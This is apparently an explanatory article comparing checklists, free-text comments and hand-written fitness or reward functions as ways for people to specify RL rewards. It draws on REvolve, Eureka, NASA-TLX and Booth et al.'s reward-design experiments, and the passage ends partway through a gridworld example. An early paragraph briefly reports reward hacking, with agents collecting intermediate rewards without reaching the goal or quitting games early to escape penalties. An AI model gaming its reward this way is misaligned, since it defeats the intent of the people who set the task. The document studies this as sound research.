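# Human effort in specifying rewards: attribute checklists, free-text feedback and hand-written fitness functions

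## The three kinds of human input and how their effort is counted

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates what it did, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers in future. In chess, the number can come from the rules, which define a win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that in many other applications success is hard to define formally or to measure, and a person has to convey what good behaviour is. That person can tick boxes on a list of attributes, write comments in plain language, or write a formula that scores behaviour. The choice affects how much time, skill and concentration the person needs, and how much work is left for others.

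### One judgement in three forms

Suppose somebody watches a simulated car and concludes that it avoids collisions but steers jerkily. On an attribute checklist, a fixed list of aspects to mark, they would tick "collision avoidance" as satisfactory and "smooth steering" as needing improvement. To give free-text feedback, they might write in a comment box, "It never hits anything, but it keeps twitching the wheel, even on a straight road."

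As a formula the judgement takes more deciding. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, a study in which a language model writes scoring code and people judge the resulting behaviour, give an expert's version for comparison. It measures jerkiness by the standard deviation of the last four steering actions and adds the result to three other terms, for position on the road, speed and distance from obstacles:

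$$r_{\text{smooth}} = -0.5 \times \text{std}(\text{last four steering actions})$$

$$r_{\text{total}} = c_1 r_{\text{position}} + c_2 r_{\text{smooth}} + c_3 r_{\text{speed}} + c_4 r_{\text{obstacle}}$$

In the untuned version, every weight $c$ is 0.25. Suppose the car's steering swings between 0.4 and −0.4, within the simulator's range of −0.8 to 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.4 and the smoothness term is −0.2, which becomes a penalty of 0.05 at that step after weighting. Driving within the target speed range adds 0.25, so the penalty for twitching is a fifth of the reward for correct speed. Someone who ticks a box or writes a sentence doesn't have to decide whether that ratio is right.

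A formula of this sort is a reward function: it gives a number to each step of behaviour, and training tries to maximise the total. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. One recorded run of a policy is a rollout, and evaluators, the people who judge rollouts, usually watch them as videos. A fitness function is also a formula, but it scores the finished behaviour of a trained policy and is used to compare policies or reward functions. For example, the fitness of Hazra and colleagues' simulated humanoid is its average forward speed over 1,000 steps, or zero if it falls before the end. The expert's reward function for the same robot adds 15 points for every step spent at a healthy height and subtracts a little for strenuous movements, because a learner that only ever scored zero for falling would have little to learn from.

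Such helpful extras can lead to reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues describe agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that left a game early to escape negative rewards.

### From input to training signal

The computer runs a formula at every step without anyone having to interpret it, because the reward engineer (the person, or nowadays the language model, that writes such code) has already done any interpreting needed.

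Checklist ticks and free-text feedback need more processing than a hand-written fitness function before they can serve as rewards. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a framework drawn from a survey of 141 papers, uses the term "translation algorithm" for the step that turns raw human input into a target, meaning the piece of behaviour the input is about, and a value for that target. This step can be trivial for a button or a slider, but language requires a statistical model, which introduces its own errors. The paper's simplest example is a sentiment classifier that reads a comment and outputs −1, 0 or +1.

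REvolve uses a template to turn checklist answers into a sentence, although they could simply be scored as +1 for a satisfactory attribute and −1 for a poor one. The language model GPT-4, acting as reward engineer, reads the sentence and revises the reward code. In one published example, the evaluators approved of the car's collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed and handling of turns and marked only its steering as poor. GPT-4 then squared the steering deviation in the smoothness term, so that large swings were penalized more and small corrections less. A free-text comment can go to GPT-4 without the template.

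The ticks in REvolve accompany a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two rollouts is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which replaces the hand-written reward function with a learned one, also usually uses comparisons. Engineers first train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which behaviour people prefer, on human judgements. They then train a policy to score well on that model. Kaufmann and colleagues list several advantages of separating the two stages: engineers can test the reward model on its own, the policy can train on rollouts that nobody has judged, and the evaluators need not be present during policy training.

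### How comparisons become scores

A comparison yields a winner and no number. The bridge from one to the other is, in most reward models, the Bradley–Terry formula, an older statistical device for deriving rankings from paired contests. If the model gives rollout A the score $s_A$ and rollout B the score $s_B$, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

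With $s_A = 2$ and $s_B = 1$, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the result depends only on the difference between the scores.

Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picks A and 1.31 if the evaluator picks B, so a choice of B shifts the scores towards B more strongly than a choice of A would shift them towards A. If A wins 73 of 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or 0.99, close to the starting gap. If A wins all 100, these comparisons alone would push the gap up without limit. A rollout's score is commonly the sum of the model's scores for its steps, so a network trained on judgments of whole videos can supply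 a reward at each step.

Elo ratings follow the same curve as Bradley–Terry scores but on a different scale, where a Bradley–Terry gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Chess federations use Elo ratings, and Hazra and colleagues use them to rank policies without a reward model.

The formula assumes that every rollout can be placed on a single scale from worse to better. When one evaluator cares about smoothness and another about speed, the formula treats their disagreement as uncertainty about one shared preference and produces a compromise that may suit neither.

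### Counting the hours

A simple account will serve to compare the styles:

$$\text{total effort} = \text{set-up} + (\text{items} \times \text{time per item}) + \text{checking}$$

Checking the input means finding out whether the ticks on a checklist led to the intended change, whether the interpreter understood the comment, or whether the formula rewards what its writer intended. Different people do these checks.

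| | Set-up | Each item | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute checklist | A designer chooses and words the attributes and builds the form | An evaluator watches and ticks | A reward engineer compares the ticks with the change that followed |
| Free-text feedback | A designer writes instructions; an engineer builds the step that interprets comments | An evaluator watches, finds words and types | Somebody reads a sample of comments against their interpretation |
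| Hand-written formula | A reward engineer picks variables, writes terms and sets weights | No human time, since the computer scores every step | The engineer, or preferably someone else, watches rollouts that score well and looks for bad behaviour |

This account covers one round. When checking finds a fault, part of the set-up has to be redone. With formulas, this happens often enough that the number of rounds can matter more than how long each one takes.

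Whether a checklist or an open comment box takes less effort depends on the number of items to be judged. Suppose a checklist takes six hours longer to prepare and saves a minute on every item, reading time included. The comment box then takes less time overall for fewer than 360 items. A team that expects to judge fifty rollouts has no reason to spend long on the wording of attributes, unless it wants to compare the answers later, which is laborious with comments.

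The time spent on each item is at least the time needed to watch it. Hazra and colleagues showed clips of about 30 to 40 seconds, so watching a pair one after the other takes at least a minute before the evaluator makes any kind of decision.

Differences in skill make hours of effort hard to add up, because an hour of one person's time does not replace an hour of another's. Metz and colleagues separate tasks that large parts of the population can judge from those that need rare expertise, such as programming. Most adults can tell that a car is twitching, but writing the smoothness term takes someone who can program, knows which variables the simulator exposes and has some sense of how a learner will exploit a loophole. It is safer to count the hours of evaluators, designers and engineers separately than to add them up early.

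### Ease and expressiveness

Hours don't measure how tiring the work is. Metz and colleagues name seven qualities of good feedback, two of which concern the person who gives it. *Ease* is how much cognitive effort and time the feedback takes, which they divide into cognitive load, time and the prior knowledge the task requires. *Expressiveness* is how well the feedback lets people communicate what they intend. A list with five attributes may be easy to fill in but have no place to say that the car brakes late at crossings.

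The two qualities often conflict, and the framework gives no way to weigh one against the other. According to the framework, simple, explicit feedback can be the right choice for tasks with a clearly defined outcome, but it recommends richer forms for open-ended tasks. Its claim that people will find descriptive feedback more expressive is explicitly a hypothesis. The framework is ambiguous about how easy free text is. It classes natural language as implicit feedback, which it describes as typically taking little or no conscious effort, but it also singles out descriptions as demanding. Both can be true, because a muttered remark takes less effort than a written paragraph. A comment box on a form requires something closer to the paragraph, and only a trial with real evaluators will show how taxing it is.

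To measure expressiveness, they suggest asking people how satisfied they were, offering several kinds of input and seeing which one people choose, or counting how often people add unprompted remarks. Counting remarks is a useful way to test a checklist, because if evaluators keep adding them, the list is missing something.

### Measuring cognitive load

The usual instrument for cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, a chapter of 1988, drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, among them aircraft simulations. Six scales came out of that work:

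- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding and remembering the task took
- physical demand
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt
- performance: how well the person believes it went, with the poor end counting as high load
- effort: how hard the person had to work to do that well
- frustration

In the procedure from NASA's manual, the person first marks each scale on a line of 20 intervals, which yields a rating from 0 to 100. From each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person then picks the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times it is picked, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the weighted sum of the ratings divided by 15.

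An evaluator who has just judged twenty pairs of driving videos might rate mental demand 60, effort 50, frustration 45, temporal demand 40, performance 30 and physical demand 5, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order. The weighted sum is 745 and the score is 49.7. A plain average of the six ratings is only 38.3, because it counts physical demand, which hardly matters to someone sitting at a screen, as much as mental demand.

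Many researchers still use the plain average, which they call Raw TLX. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two versions. Some found the raw version more sensitive, some less and some equally so, and she concluded that "you can take your pick". A more serious dispute is whether any single total is meaningful. Hart takes the frequent correlation between the scales as a sign that they all measure some aspect of one thing. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, cite factor analyses which suggest that the index may not be a good unitary measure, and they tried replacing the frustration and performance items. Reporting all six scales next to the total takes no extra work and keeps the result usable on either view. It also helps with diagnosis, because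 frustration with a checklist and time pressure in a comment box need different fixes.

Several cautions from Hart's review apply to comparing input styles. A demanding task affects the ratings of later tasks, so evaluators should use the styles in varying order. There is no accepted threshold for excessive load, so a difference between two styles, rated by the same people on the same videos, is much more informative than a single score of 50. Monitoring tasks in which almost nothing happens can also score high because boredom adds to the load, so a long checklist of obvious items may not feel easy.

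The manual also reports that, in a helicopter simulation and a supervisory-control simulation, ratings people gave afterwards while watching a visual replay correlated highly with those they had given on the spot. Evaluators can therefore finish a batch before they fill in the questionnaire.

### Response time, fatigue and disagreement

The six scales do not include fatigue. An earlier version of the index had nine scales, one of them for fatigue, which its developers dropped because they found it irrelevant to workload. A study concerned with tired evaluators must therefore measure fatigue separately, most obviously through response time. Metz and colleagues recommend response time as a proxy for cognitive demand, especially when it is tracked over a session. Evaluators who speed up, however, may have learned the task or may have stopped paying attention. The designer can distinguish the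 two by repeating a few early items near the end, since careless evaluators will be less consistent with their earlier answers than practised ones.

Repeated items measure how consistent a person is with themselves. Disagreement between people is a separate quantity and needs a chance baseline. If ties aren't allowed, two evaluators who toss coins agree on half of all comparisons, so 75% agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On a checklist, the baseline may be much higher. If both evaluators mark "collision avoidance" as good nine times in ten, regardless of what they saw, they will agree 82% of the time.

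Disagreement between evaluators adds to the effort because it calls for more judgments. Suppose each evaluator picks the better rollout three times in four. A majority vote of three independent evaluators is right 84% of the time, but takes three times as much watching. Voting helps correct lapses of attention, but when evaluators differ in taste, more votes only show which taste is more common. Metz and colleagues therefore want designers to distinguish real differences between sources from the variation in one person's repeated answers.

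### How much information an answer can carry

Information theory limits how much each kind of answer can convey. A comparison without ties has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit. A tie button raises the limit to log₂(3), about 1.6 bits. Five attributes, each marked good, marked bad or left unmarked, allow 243 patterns, so the limit is 5 × log₂(3), about 7.9 bits. Four weights, each set to one of a hundred values, could carry up to 26.6 bits. Text has no fixed limit because the writer can always add more words. Twenty words chosen freely from a vocabulary of a thousand could carry up to 199 bits.

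These ceilings imply that a checklist is worth eight comparisons and a short comment two hundred, which is not credible. They assume that every answer is equally likely, but real answers are lopsided. An attribute that evaluators mark as good nine times in ten yields 0.47 bits instead of 1. Errors reduce the information further. If an evaluator is right four times in five, a comparison between evenly matched rollouts conveys 0.28 bits about which is better. Attributes also overlap. A car that steers jerkily tends to wander in its lane, so the second tick partly repeats the first. With hand-set weights, the writer has to choose a second decimal place whether or not it reflects a preference.

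Translating a comment into a reward signal can discard more information than all of these. If a 200-bit comment passes through a sentiment classifier with three outputs, at most 1.6 bits remain, the same as from a comparison with a tie button, even though the evaluator took the time to write a sentence. A language model that uses the comment about the twitching wheel to rewrite the smoothness term preserves far more, provided it interprets the comment correctly. Because it may not, checking has a separate entry.

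Even faithfully translated feedback may apply to the wrong part of a rollout. An evaluator who condemns a whole rollout may have had only two seconds of it in mind, a mismatch that Metz and colleagues call partial coverage. Comments and attributes can narrow the target, and a comment about a feature of behaviour may generalise more readily than a verdict on one clip to situations the evaluator never saw. Metz and colleagues use *informativeness* to mean how much the feedback contributes to updating the model, which depends on what the model has already learned. A tick beside "smooth steering" may change the model a great deal in the first round of training but almost not at all in the tenth, if the model already predicts it.

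## Writing a fitness function by hand, worked through for a driving task

With a hand-written fitness function, most of the human work comes before anyone has seen the system behave. For a driving task, the writer has to define good driving in numbers before the car is trained. Hazra and colleagues wrote such a function for their simulated car. They used it to plot all their methods on one scale and, in a variant called REvolve Auto, to replace the human evaluators. It uses only three measurements and fits in a few lines, so it is a convenient example to work through.

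### Choosing what to measure

According to the task description, the car should drive smoothly for 1,000 time steps without crashing, keep its speed between 9.0 and 10.5 metres per second, avoid standing still, and stay as close to the centre of the road as possible. The simulator provides the car's position, orientation and speed, a collision flag, the last four steering commands, the distance to whatever is in front (up to 20 m), and the distance to the nearest of a list of waypoints along the route.

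The fitness function uses the collision flag, the speed and the waypoint distance. It needs no separate term for standing still because the speed term covers that. It has no term for smoothness, although the steering commands are available and the expert's reward function for the same car uses them.

The fitness function uses the distance to the nearest waypoint to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the road. The simulator code measures this distance to the waypoint itself and ignores the line joining the waypoints. If the waypoints are more than a metre apart, a perfectly centred car is more than half a metre from the nearest one whenever it passes the midpoint between two. The fitness function starts deducting marks at half a metre, so it would penalise the car there. The writer therefore has to know the spacing before setting the threshold.

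Outside a simulator, even a rough substitute may be hard to get. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of ways to score a robot's progress through a task, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that the variables such code needs are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable in the real world. They consider such formulas most practical in simulation or on instrumented equipment.

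### Setting thresholds and shaping the terms

The speed score $s$ gives full marks inside a band and falls in a straight line on either side of it. The target range is 9.0 to 10.5 m/s, and a tolerance of 1 m/s widens it to between 8.0 and 11.5. The distance score $g$ has the same shape on one side only:

$$s(v)=\begin{cases}1 & 8.0\le v\le 11.5\\[2pt] \max\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{\min(|v-8.0|,\,|v-11.5|)}{3.5}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

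$$g(d)=\begin{cases}1 & d\le 0.5\\[2pt] \max\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{d-0.5}{0.5}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The fitness is the plain average of the two, except that a collision scores −1 and penalties apply when the vehicle is slower than 2.5 m/s, faster than 15 m/s, or more than 4 m from the waypoint.

Small mistakes are easy to make in a formula like this. In the published version, the band of speeds that earns full marks ends at 10.5 m/s, but the text beside it gives the band as 8.0 to 11.5. As written, the formula would give a car 0.74 at 10.6 m/s and 1 at 11.5, so a car slightly over the target could raise its score by speeding up. This is probably a misprint, but the same mistake in working code would be hard to spot without plotting the curve.

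The outer limits are also puzzling. As the car slows, the speed score is already zero at 4.5 m/s, before the car reaches the 2.5 m/s limit. The distance score is zero from 1 m, although the failure distance is 4 m. The limits therefore matter only if crossing one sets the whole score to zero, as the layout of the formula suggests. According to the accompanying text, however, crossing a limit sets only the affected half to zero. A car driving along the centre line at 2 m/s would score 0 under that reading of the formula and 0.5 under the text.

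The list of constants has ten entries, but two can be derived from the others, so the writer has to supply eight: the collision penalty, the two ends of the target speed range, the speed tolerance, the two outer speed limits, the distance tolerance and the failure distance. The formula contains three more that aren't in the list: the width over which each of the two scores falls to zero, and the equal split between speed and distance. The function therefore needs eleven numbers to score three measurements. Counted the same way, the expert's reward function needs thirteen, including its four weights.

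A reward function for training also needs a different shape from a fitness function, because it has to reward a learner more for being half a metre off course than for being a metre off. The expert's position term, $e^{-0.2(d^2-0.25)}$, is still 0.86 at a distance of 1 m, where the fitness function gives nothing. The fitness function can be stricter because it is only used to score finished drives.

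### Setting priorities

Suppose two trained cars each hold a constant speed and a constant distance from the waypoints. One travels at 9.5 m/s, 0.3 m from the waypoints, and constantly twitches its steering wheel. The other travels at 7 m/s, 0.7 m from the waypoints, and steers smoothly.

| | Speed score | Distance score | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smooth car | 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71 | 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.60 | 0.66 |

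Many passengers would rather sit in the smooth car, but the twitching car gets a perfect score.

Equal weights still set a trade-off between speed and distance. Each metre per second outside the speed band lowers the fitness by 0.14, as does each 14 cm outside the distance tolerance. This trade-off depends as much on the slopes as on the weights. If the distance score fell to zero over 25 cm instead of 50, each centimetre would lower the fitness by twice as much, even with both weights still at one half.

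The collision penalty is weaker than it looks. If −1 replaces the score for the whole drive, a car that is otherwise perfect but crashes in 17% of its drives averages 0.66, the same as the smooth car, which never crashes. Under this scoring, driving 2.5 m/s faster and 40 cm closer to the line makes up for crashing in about one drive in six, which hardly anyone who writes −1 intends.

### Training, watching and revising

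The formula scores one speed and one distance, but a drive has a thousand of each. Hazra and colleagues do not state how to combine them, and the choice can change the result. A car that alternates between 5 and 14 m/s has an average speed of 9.5 m/s, which earns a speed score of 1. If the writer instead scores each step and averages the scores, the same car gets 0.21.

The results from Hazra and colleagues suggest that they averaged the fitness score over steps. They trained cars in heavier traffic to test whether the reward functions worked in new surroundings. The best reward function from REvolve produced a car with a fitness of 0.68, although its drives lasted an average of only 135 of the 1,000 steps. A human driver completed all 1,000 and scored 0.75. Drives in this simulator end early when the car collides or breaks a speed limit, so the 0.68 would be hard to explain if the penalty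 replaced the score for the whole drive. In an average over 135 steps, a crash affects only one step and lowers the result by about 0.01.

Anyone who watched those drives would notice the problem at once, so watching them is part of the job. One fix is to multiply the score by the share of the drive completed. This lowers the car's score to 0.09 and leaves the human driver's at 0.75.

To penalize the twitching wheel, the writer could add a smoothness score that is 1 for a steady wheel and 0 for the twitching car. This score needs a weight and at least two more thresholds, for where the deductions start and end. With equal weights on all three scores, the smooth car wins by 0.77 to 0.67. But if smoothness gets less than about 26% of the total weight, with the rest split evenly, the twitching car still comes first. A person is unlikely to have a firm opinion on whether smoothness deserves 20%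 or 30%.

If the team has kept the logs, a computer can rescore old drives with a revised formula in seconds. Choices the team has already made using the old formula are harder to undo. The reward function that scored best then may no longer do so, and the alternatives may be gone.

### Searching for weights

Since weights are hard to choose by thinking, reward engineers often try several settings and keep the best. Hazra and colleagues did so for the four weights in the expert's reward function. They list 17 settings with the fitness that each achieved. These are six of them:

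| Position | Smoothness | Speed | Obstacles | Fitness | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.653 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.630 | 2 |
| 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.606 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.603 | 4 |
| 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.415 | 14 |
| 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.256 | 17 |

The weights matter, since the best setting scores two and a half times as much as the worst. Whether the search found good weights is less clear, because equal weights, which take no thought to choose, came fourth, only 0.05 behind the best setting.

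The setting in fourteenth place casts doubt even on that small gap. Its weights are 24%, 31%, 24% and 21% of their total, close to an equal split, yet it scored 0.415 while equal weights scored 0.603. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor does not change which behaviour earns the most reward, although it can change how well a learner finds that behaviour. The difference must therefore come from the modest shift towards smoothness, the larger scale or luck in training. There is no way to tell which, because the list gives one score per setting and no spread. Since settings with near-equal proportions can score 0.19 apart, a lead of 0.05 is weak evidence that the winning weights are better.

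These seventeen irregularly spaced settings are closer to a random sample than to the exhaustive grid search that Hazra and colleagues describe. A grid with only three values per weight would have 81 settings, and one with ten values would have 10,000. They probably stopped at seventeen because each setting requires training a new policy, and a batch of sixteen took about 50 hours in their main driving experiment.

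The fitness function used to pick the winning weights has no smoothness term, so a jerkier ride would not in itself have counted against them. In the earlier steering example, those weights reduce the penalty for twitching from a fifth of the reward for correct speed to less than a sixth. When new evaluators later compared videos of five trained policies and one human driver, Hazra and colleagues found that the car trained on the expert's tuned reward function came last.

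### Eureka and the circularity argument

The weight search takes the terms as given and varies only four numbers. A language model can rewrite the terms as well. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, gave this job to GPT-4 in a procedure with five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward code, and writes 16 reward functions.
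2. The computer trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. The fitness function scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the winning reward function with a summary of its training, which lists the value of each reward term and the fitness at intervals.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of the winner, and the cycle repeats.

Ma and colleagues made five runs of five cycles for each task, producing up to 400 reward functions. On 29 simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards beat those written by human experts 83% of the time. When GPT-4 saw only the fitness values instead of the full summary in step 4, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%, presumably because the model couldn't tell from a single number which term to change.

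In Eureka, the language model writes the reward function, but people still supply the fitness function. Hazra and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. They argue that anyone who can write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward function just as easily, in which case that person would not need Eureka. Hazra and colleagues instead have human evaluators judge fitness.

For many of Eureka's tasks, judging a result in code is plainly easier than rewarding every step towards it, which contradicts the argument's premise that the two are about equally hard. The fitness function for opening a cabinet checks whether the door has moved past 0.39. For the running humanoid, it is the distance gained since the last timestep. Most of the others are also one line long, and they came with the benchmarks.

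The humanoid task in REvolve shows the difference between the two functions. The fitness function returns the robot's average speed, or zero if it falls, so it has no weights to tune. The expert's reward function gives 15 points for every upright step, plus 3.125 points for each metre per second of speed. Leaving out a small penalty for effort, a robot that shuffles along at 0.1 m/s for all 1,000 steps gets a reward of about 15,300, while one that runs at 3 m/s and falls after 990 steps gets about 24,100. Their fitness scores are 0.1 and zero. The reward function's ranking is more useful for training, since the runner has nearly learned the task. The fitness function is easy to write because it can ignore such near misses.

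The third task in REvolve, in which a robotic hand opens a door, shows the same contrast:

$$F=\begin{cases}\dfrac{75}{70}-\dfrac{\text{steps}}{700} & \text{if the door opens}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

The score runs from 1 for opening the door in 50 steps to 0.5 for taking all 400. The expert's reward function for the hand has ten constants, spread across terms for the distance from palm to handle, the angle of the door, the speed of the joints and bonuses at three stages of opening. The published version also shows how such formulas can go wrong, because its handle term has a plus sign, which would reward the hand for staying away from the handle, while the accompanying text describes the opposite.

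One-line tests need checking too. Eureka's task list includes DoorCloseInward, which is officially described as a task where a closed door has to be opened. The success test requires the variable "door_handle_dist" to be below 0.5. From the name, description and test alone, a reader can't tell whether the door should end up open or shut.

The comparison videos test the argument more directly. REvolve Auto and the automatic version of Eureka both used the hand-written fitness functions to choose among rewards that GPT-4 had written. Hazra and colleagues report that, in all three tasks, human evaluators ranked the resulting policies above those trained on the expert's reward. For driving, the Elo ratings were 1529 for REvolve Auto, 1411 for automatic Eureka and 1397 for the expert. The hand-written fitness functions were therefore good enough to find better rewards than the expert's, which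 should not happen if writing a fitness function is as hard as writing a reward. However, the comparison was uneven, because REvolve Auto went through 112 reward functions per task, whereas the expert's driving reward had 17 settings of its weights.

The circularity argument is strongest for driving, where the fitness function needed nearly as many numbers as the reward function, left out one of the qualities the task description asked for, and gave crashes little effect on the score. People's idea of good driving has many parts that no single measurement captures. The argument is much weaker for opening a door, because a program can check the result. Running falls in between. Speed without falling is easy to score, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not fully match what people want, and most of the people they asked preferred a slower humanoid with a steadier gait.

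Ma and colleagues also suggest why people can write a fitness function but struggle to write a reward function. When they gave Eureka a human-written reward function to start from, it improved on that function even where the original was poor. From this they conjecture that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at building rewards from them. Choosing variables takes mostly common sense, while shaping rewards takes experience with how learners respond. A fitness function relies more on common sense, at least when it needs only one or two variables.

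### When a language model writes the reward in one attempt

Eureka's first reward functions were often worse than the human ones, and it overtook them through repeated selection. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used a language model without repeated selection. Their method starts with a ready-made reward function and adds a correction learned from pairwise comparisons. For one version of the starting reward, they gave GPT-5 the task and the simulator's source code and asked for a reward function. They kept the one that ran best out of five candidates and did not let the model revise it.

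One task was to make a two-legged robot walk. GPT-5 picked out sensible variables, namely forward speed $v$, uprightness $u$ (from −1 to 1) and torso height $h$, and combined them like this:

$$r = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v-1}{0.25}\right)^2} + 0.5\cdot\frac{1+u}{2} + 0.5\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{h-1.2}{0.2}\right)^2}$$

The benchmark's own reward function multiplies a posture score by a speed score, and the speed score stays at its maximum above 1 m/s. For a robot that is upright and at the right height, the two give the following shares of their maximum:

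| Forward speed | GPT-5's reward | Benchmark's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 50% | 17% |
| 0.25 m/s | 51% | 38% |
| 0.5 m/s | 57% | 58% |
| 1 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 m/s | 57% | 100% |
| 2 m/s | 50% | 100% |

Under GPT-5's formula, a robot walking at 2 m/s earns no more than one standing still. The formula harms training more at low speeds, because a robot that has just learned to stand gains almost no reward from its first slow steps, so training barely reinforces them. Cao and colleagues found that learning was slower when it started from this formula than from a simple penalty for leaning over.

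Whether the upper half of the table is a mistake depends on what the robot was supposed to do. The prompt was to "walk normally", and the source code set a walking-speed constant to 1. A person could reasonably conclude that 2 m/s is too fast. The benchmark treats 1 m/s as a minimum, but Cao and colleagues had deliberately withheld the formula that sets this minimum. GPT-5 had to guess a threshold that the people who set the task had never put into words, as a new reward engineer would.

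Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of starting reward on simulated manipulation tasks such as pressing a button or opening a door, and GPT-5's rewards worked best. That advantage depended on the reward code having access to the right measurements. In two tasks where the robot saw only camera images, the code could use the object's initial position but not its current one. Policies trained on GPT-5's reward alone almost never succeeded at these tasks until the correction learned from comparisons supplied the missing goal.

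GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may guess better, but they would still depend on the information in the task description and the available variables. Zhang and colleagues say the reliability of generated reward code depends on whether the code, the variables and the features built from them capture the intended objective. They also warn that a reward can improve a policy without accurately tracking progress on the task, so a rising success rate does not prove that the formula measures what its user intended.

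## Why people find weights hard to set, and what helps them

Ma and colleagues conjectured that designers know which variables matter but are less skilled at building rewards from them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested only the skill of building rewards, by supplying the variables and watching 30 people choose four numbers for the reward.

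### Thirty experts and four numbers

All the participants had either done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour, and those with the ten best results earned a bonus.

The Hungry Thirsty task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature lives for 200 steps. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants assigned a reward to each of four states (hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither), picked a learning algorithm and its settings, trained the creature, and revised their choices if they disliked the result.

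Booth and colleagues then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward function. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions led to the intended behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, although the researchers had told participants that the corners would be random.

When choosing rewards, 83% of the participants rated how good it was to be in each state. This caused most of the failures, because training maximises the sum of the rewards over all steps. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that relieving thirst mattered more than relieving hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. They set the rewards to 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both.

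This is a reasonable ranking of states, since the creature has to drink before it can eat, but the creature collects the 0.3 again at every step it spends beside the water. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. A round trip earns nine rewards of 0.3 on the way out, about ten rewards of 1 until thirst returns, and nine of −1 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 points in 28 steps. Standing at the water and drinking earns 8.4 points in the same time. The calculation even overestimates what the trip earns, because it assumes that the creature never gets thirsty on the way out. Booth and colleagues confirmed that the best policy under these rewards is to keep drinking indefinitely.

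If the only reward had been one point for every step without hunger, the trip would have earned ten points and the drinking none. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward alone, yet 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties meant to guide the learner. Only 30% mentioned at any point that rewards accumulate.

### Weights that suit one algorithm

The participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and the one they submitted was often not their best. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several functions and whose final one worked at least in the easy layout. They retrained agents on every function these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded a function that, with at least one of the algorithms, beat their final one by four or more hunger-free steps per life. One participant had discarded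 a function with which the creature averaged 28 such steps during training, and submitted one that averaged 0.2 with the same algorithm.

Booth and colleagues say people overfit when they adjust the reward until it works with the algorithm they are using, and it then works badly with others. Their test makes overfitting easy to find, because someone with several discarded attempts and three algorithms has many chances to be counted. When they instead averaged each function's results over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

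An experiment without participants gives firmer evidence. Booth and colleagues trained creatures on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by hunger-free steps. They then ranked them again with a different discount factor, a number below 1 by which a learner multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between the rankings for two learning rates, which control how strongly each experience changes the policy.

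So whether a set of weights is good depends on the settings used in training. This matters because people usually find weights by trial and error. In a survey of 24 practitioners, also by Booth and colleagues, 92% had refined their latest reward function this way. A simple precaution is to retrain with a second algorithm or discount factor before settling on the weights.

### A gridworld where dawdling wins

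A smaller example shows why the discount factor has so much influence. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox asks the audience to design rewards for a robot that should reach a goal cell as fast as possible. An obvious design gives one point for each move towards the goal and nothing for other moves.

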